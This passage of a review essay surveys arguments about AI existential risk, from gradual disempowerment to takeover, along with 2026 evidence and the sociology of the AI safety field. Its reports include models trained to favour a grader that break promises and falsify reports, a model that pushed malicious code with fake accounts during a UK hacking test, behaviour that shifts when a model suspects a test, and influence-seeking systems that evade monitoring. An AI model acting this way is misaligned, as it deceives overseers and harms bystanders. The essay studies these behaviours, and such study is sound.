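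Law enforcement is one of his examples. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city asks an AI system to reduce reported burglaries. The first million dollars spent on prevention stops 100 burglaries, the second stops 50, the third 25, and so on. Each million spent discouraging victims from reporting removes 40 reports. With a budget of two million dollars, the system does best by spending everything on prevention, and the statistics are accurate. With ten million, it spends two million on prevention and eight million on discouraging victims. Reports fall by 470, but burglaries fall by only 150. A less capable system might never have found the second method.

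The city could respond by surveying victims directly, and Christiano expects fixes like this to work for a while. As the systems become more complicated, people will need AI to check AI, and the checkers will have measurable targets of their own. All the organizations and systems pursuing simple targets will resist large reforms. Countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because for some time they really will be getting richer.

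The early steps of Christiano's argument are easy to believe, since schools and police forces already distort their work to meet targets. The last step, from bad measures to existential catastrophe, needs much more support because it requires that people permanently lose the ability to replace those measures. Christiano asserts that human reasoning will fall that far behind, but he doesn't show when or why it must.

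Christiano also describes a more violent ending. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence for its own purposes will perform well to get more responsibility. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce such a system, but he finds it very plausible that it would happen by default. The systems would stay useful until people could no longer recover from many of them failing at once, perhaps during a war or after a serious cyberattack, because behaving well would then no longer gain them influence. In a comment on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that readers easily miss the military side of this, since by then every effective army would consist of machines.

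People would have put the systems in charge of those armies, so the systems wouldn't have to conquer them. The best time to intervene is therefore before people give AI a job they can't take back. Governments can keep the ability to run essential services without AI, and researchers can look for ways to judge work that is too complicated for people to check directly. Christiano also warns that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that alarms them enough to deal with the underlying problem.

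### Obedient systems and unnecessary people

People could also lose control to AI systems that do exactly what their owners ask. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) assumes that AI systems can fill almost every human role more cheaply than people can, including in management, art and companionship. Such systems would be very capable, but the argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in their abilities or on the systems conspiring with each other.

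Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that institutions serve people reasonably well, and give two reasons. People deliberately influence institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also can't function without people. About 60 percent of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this dependence protects them, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

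The process begins when companies replace workers because their competitors are doing so. Wages shrink, so people have less money to influence what the economy produces. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of workers, and they replace police and officials with machines that don't disobey orders. Meanwhile, people get more of their news, entertainment and friendship from AI, which affects what they want and how well they can organize. In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little influence. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

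Trying to fix one part can weaken another. If a government gives everyone an income from taxes on AI profits, people can still buy food, but they now rely on the government for that income, and it no longer depends on them.

Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of states that live on oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Its history suggests that strong institutions, if built early enough, can survive when a government comes to depend somewhat less on its citizens. It doesn't show what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

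Kulveit and colleagues point out that alignment research that makes individual systems follow their designers' intentions would not prevent this catastrophe. They expect governments to like AI officials partly because well-controlled ones won't take bribes or refuse orders on principle. Making systems more reliably obedient could therefore even speed up the catastrophe, by making them more attractive replacements for people who might refuse.

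Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem first, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how complicated laws have become. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenue, and restrict AI ownership of assets. They expect such limits to work only temporarily, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to avoid it. For the longer term, Kulveit and colleagues want research on keeping whole networks of people, institutions and AI systems responsive to human interests, but they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

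### Damage that builds up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones, which AI of limited power could cause. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event with one main cause, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

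In her example, AI contributes to a catastrophe without needing goals of its own. By 2040, convincing fakes have made people doubt every source of information, and criminals use AI to break into household devices and power grids. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and automated trading makes markets unstable. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any authority can't agree on what has happened. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

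Invented numbers can illustrate why weakened resilience could matter so much. Suppose only a once-in-500-years shock could bring down civilization today. The chance of at least one in the next 30 years is about 6 percent. If society becomes so fragile that a once-in-50-years shock would be enough, the chance rises to about 45 percent, even though shocks are no more frequent.

Karnofsky holds nearly the opposite view of resilience, writing on Cold Takes that civilization came through two world wars without seeming close to collapse. If unemployment and propaganda were the worst dangers from AI, he says, he would probably still be working on poverty. Kasirzadeh answers this kind of doubt by pointing out that the modern world is much more interconnected than the civilizations that fell in the past, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. But interconnection also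 helped the world recover from Covid-19, because it let scientists share the virus's genetic sequence within weeks and produce vaccines within a year. Her scenario makes a terrible decade believable, but she doesn't show that the damage would be permanent. She gives no probabilities and calls for computer simulations to test the idea.

Her route offers more chances to intervene than any other, because interrupting any of the disruptions helps. She recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system, along with central oversight of the most advanced AI. This would fill a gap Chin describes in which AI companies typically test their own systems for abilities related to weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control, but people have done less to manage the risks that arise after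 release. Testing one system at a time can't reveal how several would interact in a crisis.

Cegłowski and O'Sullivan accuse people who fear superintelligence of neglecting surveillance and exploitation. If Kasirzadeh is right, those harms are early stages of an existential catastrophe, so a researcher who worked on reducing them would also be reducing existential risk.

### Would people let it happen?

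Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks the accounts of gradual catastrophe leave out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) says that all the feedback described in Kasirzadeh's paper and the one by Kulveit and colleagues makes the danger worse. In his reading, society slides towards disaster while people look on. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organize and fight back, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 and farm labourers did in the 1830s.

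Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. For example, the European Union may cushion job losses with its labour laws and welfare systems, and the Chinese Communist Party can slow or redirect AI by command. Within a country, people whose income or closest companion depends on AI may form a bloc to defend it, and those who have lost work or autonomy may form another against it. He therefore expects many branching futures, some of them violent.

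His description of the two papers is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI-equipped police could suppress protest. Kasirzadeh includes temporary recoveries in her diagram of the process and argues that society's capacity to correct itself shrinks over time. So they do consider resistance, although briefly, and expect it to fail.

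Whether resistance would fail depends on what gives people leverage. The textile workers lost. Later workers won shorter hours and safer factories largely by striking, which worked because employers needed them. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 for the same reason. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which employers no longer need workers, so the history of strikes doesn't show that people could win there. But people would still have votes, courts and their numbers for some time, and the farm labourers of the 1830s slowed the spread of threshing machines even though farmers had plenty of other workers to hire. Resistance is most likely to succeed early, while the economy still depends on people, and it could leave behind laws that outlast their bargaining power.

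AI companies already face plenty of resistance. In *Big AI to humanity*, the lawyer Butterick (2026) counts 142 US lawsuits over AI and copyright, and he represents plaintiffs in eight of them. Governments can also act quickly. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic in mid-2026 to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable systems, and the company switched them off for all customers within hours. This is evidence that governments can still restrain AI companies, but not that they will choose to. Butterick reports that the same government intervened in one of the copyright cases to support the companies' right to train on protected work.

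Resistance won't necessarily make the outcome safer either. A violent struggle between supporters and opponents of AI would be another shock of the kind Kasirzadeh worries about. Jedlička accepts that disempowerment or an AI takeover could still happen. His objection is a good reason to doubt that the path to disaster would be smooth, and to expect warning signs and chances to change course, but it doesn't show that disaster is unlikely.

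Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that happens before superintelligence exists, because people expect it to arrive. He thinks talk of AI as a saviour or destroyer could help cause one. If enough people believe the prophecy and act to stop it, they may prevent what it predicts. Religious framing could therefore affect the future of AI through politics even if it didn't affect what researchers study.

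### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call these technologies normal even though they transformed society, and they reject the picture of AI as a separate species that will either save or destroy us. They distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power to change the world around it. An AI might choose the right drug more often than any doctor, but it can't treat anyone until a hospital lets it write prescriptions. On this view, people can keep control of very capable systems by deciding what to let them do, and they will adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous.

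Christiano and Kulveit et al. would agree that AI gets much of its power from people, but they expect competition to force people to hand it over. Which side is right probably depends on whether a failure hurts whoever caused it. An airline that flies unsafe planes loses passengers and perhaps its licence, so it has good reason to be careful. A company whose chatbot gradually makes its users lonelier may lose nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence is best justified where failures are quick, obvious and harmful to whoever caused them, and the gradual accounts mostly concern failures with none of these features. Withholding power also works only on systems that can't take it themselves, for example by exploiting the security holes Karnofsky has in mind.

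In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate their position, putting more weight on how much AI may change society. They sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's potential to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects. They take both seriously themselves. They accuse many AI chief executives of taking only the potential seriously, and call that view technological determinism. They don't dismiss the possibility that AI will improve itself, and they want better evidence about it. But they expect the speed at which people and organizations change to determine how quickly AI transforms society.

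Gradual disempowerment could happen even if change is slow, since it would itself proceed at the speed of organizations. Bottlenecks give people time to respond, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend a broad set of defences. Alignment is only one of these, and they call resilience the most neglected. They have an interest in saying this because they were announcing a new organization that will work on such problems, but Kasirzadeh's argument leads to the same recommendation.

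### Which research does each account favour?

None of these writers ranks research tasks against all the other accounts, so the ratings below are inferred from the routes to harm they describe. The last column covers the case in which a single AI could overpower everyone.

| Research task | Many copies | Wrong measures | People no longer needed | Damage builds up | One AI overpowers everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
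| Monitoring and auditing AI systems in use | High | High | High | High | High, until the AI can evade it |
| Limiting what AI controls and keeping ways to manage without it | High | High | High | High | Some |
| Detecting hidden aims and deception | High | High | Low | Some | High |
| Computer security | High | Some | Low | High | Some |
| Judging work that people can't check directly | Some | High | Some | Some | High |
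| Measuring and protecting people's influence over institutions | Low | High | High | High | Low |
| Proving that aims survive unlimited self-improvement | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Specifying values for an AI that will rule the world | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |

Monitoring is the only safeguard that ranks high in every case. It could reveal stolen computing power, a police force that suppresses complaints, or failures that are spreading from one industry to another. Limits on what AI controls rank almost as high, but they matter less against an AI that can take control of anything it isn't given.

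People who disagree about superintelligence have already endorsed similar measures together. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) with forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. According to a summary of the essay, both groups want to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own and from improving itself without monitoring, and they support independent audits and openness from developers.

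Research on hidden aims and deception, which is central to alignment research, remains important in two of the four bounded accounts, so showing that no AI could become all-powerful wouldn't show that this work is a waste. But the work would do little about the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the systems have no hidden aims. Someone who finds their account the most convincing should want more people to work on economics and political institutions, and would have a reason unrelated to religion to call the field too narrow.

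The last two tasks depend on a single AI gaining permanent control. If it did, people would need to have given it values they could live with forever, and those values would have to survive every change the AI made to itself. The other accounts involve many developers, and people can correct most of their mistakes for at least some time. A cheap safety method that every company will adopt is then worth more than a perfect one that only the first company uses. But Karnofsky and Christiano also describe a point after which people can't recover, so methods that work before anyone has seen a large failure are valuable even if no single AI could rule the world.

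## What do current AI systems show?

Today's AI systems can help test two of the critics' claims. The first is that belief in superhuman AI is a matter of faith. The second, which Cegłowski made in 2016, is that AI risk cannot be studied by experiment.

### Mathematics

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found an arrangement that gives slightly more, and conjectured that the number of pairs could never grow faster than *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangements have at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will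 Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

OpenAI hadn't built the model specifically for mathematics. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, which used existing tools from algebraic number theory that apparently nobody had applied to this problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Even so, it answered a famous question that mathematicians had failed to answer for almost 80 years.

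In September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems that each carry a $1 million reward. The model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, are "fatally flawed", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, had tried and failed to prove it but had made progress on a related problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports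 that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs the day after the announcement.

Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). His guidance may explain part of the difference between August and November, so we can't attribute the whole difference to improvements in Claude.

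These results show that AI can outdo the best humans at some very hard intellectual work. Superintelligence would have to do so in nearly every cognitive task, but current systems are less consistent across tasks. Anthropic had expert teams test Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, on difficult biology tasks. In one exercise, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the allotted 16 hours without it. But Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating how new an idea was (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Expecting superintelligence therefore means extrapolating from some tasks to nearly all of them. That extrapolation may be wrong, but people can check it against each new model.

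### Why a proof isn't power

OpenAI calls mathematics a "particularly clear testbed" because the problems are precise and people can check the answers. This also makes it unusually forgiving. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model has a 1 percent chance of finding a proof each time it tries, and that a checker discards every failure at almost no cost. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

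1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 percent.

An AI that tried to seize a power station couldn't discard its failures in this way, because a failed attempt would warn the station's operators, who would improve their defences before the next attempt. No one tries to stop an AI from proving a theorem, and a proof needs no factories, raw materials or human cooperation.

A great mathematical result may have no physical use. Sawin's δ of 0.014 multiplies the number of pairs by *n*^0.014, which reaches ten only when *n* is about 10⁷¹.

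Some practical work, however, resembles mathematics. Programs can be checked with tests, and an AI can repeatedly practise breaking into a copy of a computer system. The skills AI systems use to produce proofs may therefore carry over to software and hacking sooner than to medicine or politics. This makes Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI systems rely on breaking into computers, somewhat more plausible, but it doesn't support the assumption that a superintelligence would be omnipotent.

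### Whom does a model try to please?

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's answers and training reinforces whatever scored well. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These two kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

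Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found a way to separate them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI had behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. For two styles, A and B, the researchers then compared:

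gap = (share of A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (share of A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The experiment had to set the parties against each other. In an earlier version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European Union law favoured a coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it adopted the style.

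Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run without safety training. They made 36 copies of each version, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader. The gap changed comparatively little in pairings without the grader, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to anything they had read.

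The researchers next replaced coding style with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demanded honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership demanded finishing the task by any means. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to complete its task. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise.

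| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, the late version broke fewer promises than the early one. Testing only that condition would have suggested that training had made the model more trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

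This is direct evidence that training can instil an aim its developers didn't intend, and that good behaviour can depend on what a model predicts a grader will reward. The gap could instead have stayed flat or shrunk, so the experiment partly meets the demand by Barnett and colleagues that the theory make predictions about weaker systems.

Thorstad suggests that training on a wide range of situations makes large errors less likely. Højmark and colleagues argue that wider training may not be enough, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants will score as well as one that shares its developers' aims.

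The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Since these versions of o3 had no safety training, we can't infer from the figures how released models behave. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so failing to find a gap in a new model would be weak evidence that the model has none. The method also can't show why a model seeks approval. The model might treat a high score as an end in itself, or seek approval to protect some other aim. Only a model with some further aim would closely resemble the patient systems in Karnofsky's scenario.

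### The UK incident

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents had acted against real people during a test of their hacking skills. AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026). In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). The maintainer refused, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports, and AISI found no resulting harm.

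The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and disabled some of their safeguards, and it hadn't explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. We can't conclude that it would do so as often in ordinary tasks.

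An innocent explanation is that the model thought everything was a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this by rebuilding the test as a simulation and running it again. They found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

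Mythos 5 could state that an attack would do harm and still carry it out, so the critics' objection that a clever AI would understand what people want offers little reassurance here. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two alignment problems, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

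But the model's task was only to retrieve a piece of protected data. It tried to get into computers because the assignment called for it, and there is no sign that it was pursuing lasting control of anything. The incident therefore supports the claim that a system may harm bystanders to complete an assignment, but only weakly supports the claim that AI will seek power.

AISI also stopped this failure by ending the tests and quarantining the systems involved, so people could learn from it. People don't always notice such failures so quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after a misconfiguration connected a supposedly closed test to the internet. One happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found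 no other case as serious, which suggests that such incidents are very rare.

### Signs of improvement

After the incident, Anthropic and AISI both compared Mythos 5 with other models and found it the most aggressive of those tested, while newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of dangerous misaligned behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of such assessments, tentatively agreed. Earlier in the year, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

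The "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is worse than the one Mythos 5 first received. In June, a month before the UK incident, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low". It later changed its assessment to "low rather than very low", explaining that the incidents had made it less certain.

Models may also behave better because they recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said little about how this changed the model's behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because of test awareness.

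An example with invented numbers shows how much test awareness might have to explain. Suppose an older model breaks the rules in 40 percent of scenarios and a newer one in only 4 percent. If the newer model is really just as badly behaved, but never breaks the rules when it suspects a test, suspicion would have to restrain it in 90 percent of scenarios:

1 − 4 / 40 = 0.90

If an audit found that test awareness affected the newer model in only 43 percent of similar scenarios, something else, such as better training, would have to explain part of the improvement. Højmark and colleagues change what a model has learned without mentioning it in the test, and their method could help researchers measure the effect of test awareness in real models.

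Improvement isn't uniform across companies either. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's newer model made unsanctioned attacks more often than two of its predecessors did. AISI had turned off some of the model's safeguards, and every action took place in simulation.

### What remains untested

Experiments can test the early steps of the argument that superintelligence could be catastrophic. They show that training can produce unintended aims, that a model's honesty can depend on its grader, and that a capable system may cause problems its operators didn't ask for. It is still uncertain how often this happens outside tests and how well safety training prevents it.

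There is only indirect evidence about rapid self-improvement. Mowshowitz reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. At 1.9, work that once took 19 months would take ten. An intelligence explosion would require the factor to keep rising as the models improve, and we can't tell from a single estimate whether it will.

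No result described here tests whether an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, permanently prevent people from correcting it, or kill everyone. Neither the failure of the agents in the UK incident to get past one software maintainer nor the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows whether a stronger system would succeed against governments. Researchers can test parts of a takeover, such as hacking or persuasion, but they can't test a full takeover attempt against everyone who would resist it.

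Good results from today's models may not carry over to stronger ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its low rating partly on the judgment that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. That argument would not apply to a later model that had them, however well earlier models had behaved. The report also lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Someone who expects many intermediate stages, as Barnett and colleagues do, can reasonably treat the better behaviour of newer models as progress to build on. Yudkowsky and Soares think this progress can't be relied on for the first AI strong enough to defeat humanity, and no experiment on 2026 models can settle whether they are right.

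## How do beliefs about AI risk form and spread?

Experiments can't settle some questions about superintelligence, so people have to judge incomplete evidence, partly by relying on one another. Critics suspect that beliefs about AI risk spread through the community concerned with it as a religious faith would. Sociologists have described how this community recruits, trains and argues, and surveys show how its expectations differ from other people's.

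### The epistemic culture of AI safety

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina uses the term "epistemic culture" for the ways a group of experts produces knowledge and decides what counts as known. Particle physicists work for years in teams of hundreds on a single detector, while molecular biologists run many small experiments at their own benches. These two cultures are prone to different mistakes.

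Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied this idea in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI. She takes a job building language models and reads safety research on the same forums in her spare time. Eventually she notices that the community that guided her decisions is also shaping what companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

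The study by Ahmed and colleagues is qualitative, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes it as an ethnography. Ahmed and colleagues examined four settings where the community forms and passes on its ideas: online community-building (forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Each could strengthen shared beliefs in a different way.

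On a forum where members vote on posts, newcomers mostly see what established members already like. Career advice then helps some newcomers turn their interest into a job. Someone who has given up another profession to work on AI safety has a strong motive to keep believing that the danger is real.

Forecasts can make agreement look like independent confirmation. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is *ρ*. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent forecasters:

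*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If 100 people form their forecasts separately, the correlation *ρ* is zero and the group is as informative as 100 independent forecasters. If they read the same essays and see each other's forecasts, *ρ* might be 0.5, and the group is only as informative as about two independent forecasters.

When a research paper takes a weak assumption from a forum post and later papers cite that paper, the assumption can seem better supported with each citation, even though nobody has tested it. This danger is greater for arguments about future systems than for experiments, which other people can repeat.

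Prizes show which questions a funder considers important. They can reward disagreement, though judges may prefer entries that share their assumptions. The Future Fund (2022), a philanthropic body backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for analysis that changed its basic assumptions about AI, including how likely people were to lose control of it. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize*, work could also qualify by informing a panel of superforecasters (people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts) selected by an outside company. FTX went bankrupt within months and the fund dissolved, so we can't tell whether a good objection would have changed its grants.

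Ahmed and colleagues don't measure whether the community's beliefs are true, or how much each site strengthens them. They also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their study can't show whether AI safety is unusual. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of conduct in response to their observation that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. The code would require researchers to share their materials publicly and document their work so that outsiders can challenge it, which would help whether the community's beliefs are right or wrong.

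### Who writes papers with whom?

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the AI safety community's isolation. They compared AI safety, which focuses on existential risk and controlling capable systems, with AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as bias. They presented their results at IASEAI'26, a conference on safe and ethical AI.

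A study of 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 used 216 keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. It labelled a paper "pure safety" if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, "pure ethics" if all came from the ethics list, and "mixed" otherwise. It labelled authors in the same way, based on all their papers, and then linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In the resulting network of 4,564 authors, 83.1 percent of ties joined people in the same group.

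The figure only covers co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller deliberately didn't analyse citations, so we can't infer how much the two groups read each other's work.

They also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' ties are with other safety researchers, and that the figure for ethics is 68.2 percent. It may seem odd that both are lower than the overall figure, but a tie between the groups counts against each of them and only once in the total. Out of 1,000 ties, the reported percentages imply about 469 between two safety researchers, 362 between two ethics researchers and 169 across the divide:

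- Safety: 469 / (469 + 169) ≈ 73.5 percent
- Ethics: 362 / (362 + 169) ≈ 68.2 percent
- Overall: (469 + 362) / 1,000 = 83.1 percent

If the same people had paired up at random, about 51 percent of ties would have been within a group, so the separation looks substantial. But this calculation includes no ties for authors with a mixed label, who make up about half of the network. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left these authors out or assigned each of them to one side. If they left them out, the 83.1 percent figure excludes the people who most obviously work on both subjects.

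The method also creates some of the separation it measures. Two people who have published only with each other always get the same label, because the same papers determine it, so their tie counts as within-group however open the field is. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with versions with shuffled labels or links, but shuffling breaks up such pairs, so the comparison can't correct for them.

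Their claim that a few people connect the two groups is even weaker. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. With shuffled labels the figure is 52.9 percent, which suggests that most of this concentration comes from the overall shape of the network rather than the divide between the two groups.

Like the review by Bareis and colleagues, the study leaves out preprints and forum posts, so the true separation could be larger. It is still decent evidence that the two groups seldom work together, but it does little to show that one of them is a faith. Ethics researchers also work mostly with each other, and nobody calls them religious.

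### Insularity and its defence

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that safety researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends or partners, and that many depend on donors with ties to effective altruism. The best known of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which the essay discloses is also Transformer's main funder.

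Many researchers publish first on LessWrong. To join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, they have to win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. One essay warns that in such a small community groupthink may pass for truth and a few ideas may dominate. A possible example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes its popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods, a problem caused by insularity rather than apocalyptic belief.

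One defence of the field is that its insularity has partly historical causes. For years most academics regarded alignment as a fringe subject. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to the feeling that someone is "trying to recruit you to their religion". People who couldn't find colleagues in universities had to build their own institutions. The religious comparison may therefore have helped to cause some of the insularity that critics now cite as evidence for it.

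The other defence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likens to three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science also works badly, because overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to chatbots. Working with someone you already know is quicker than vetting a stranger.

There are good reasons to publish before peer review, but they don't justify avoiding outside criticism afterwards. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. One answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

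Some people in the field share these worries. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Eight called the field too insular, and four thought its members didn't think for themselves enough. Alex Turner, who proved the theorem about power-seeking, complained of "hero worship" towards a few thought leaders. Nine of the experts worried that the field relied too much on theoretical arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

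The interviewees also disagreed about the danger. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others were more worried about misuse, inequality or the collapse of institutions. The interviewer had expected less opposition to the standard views.

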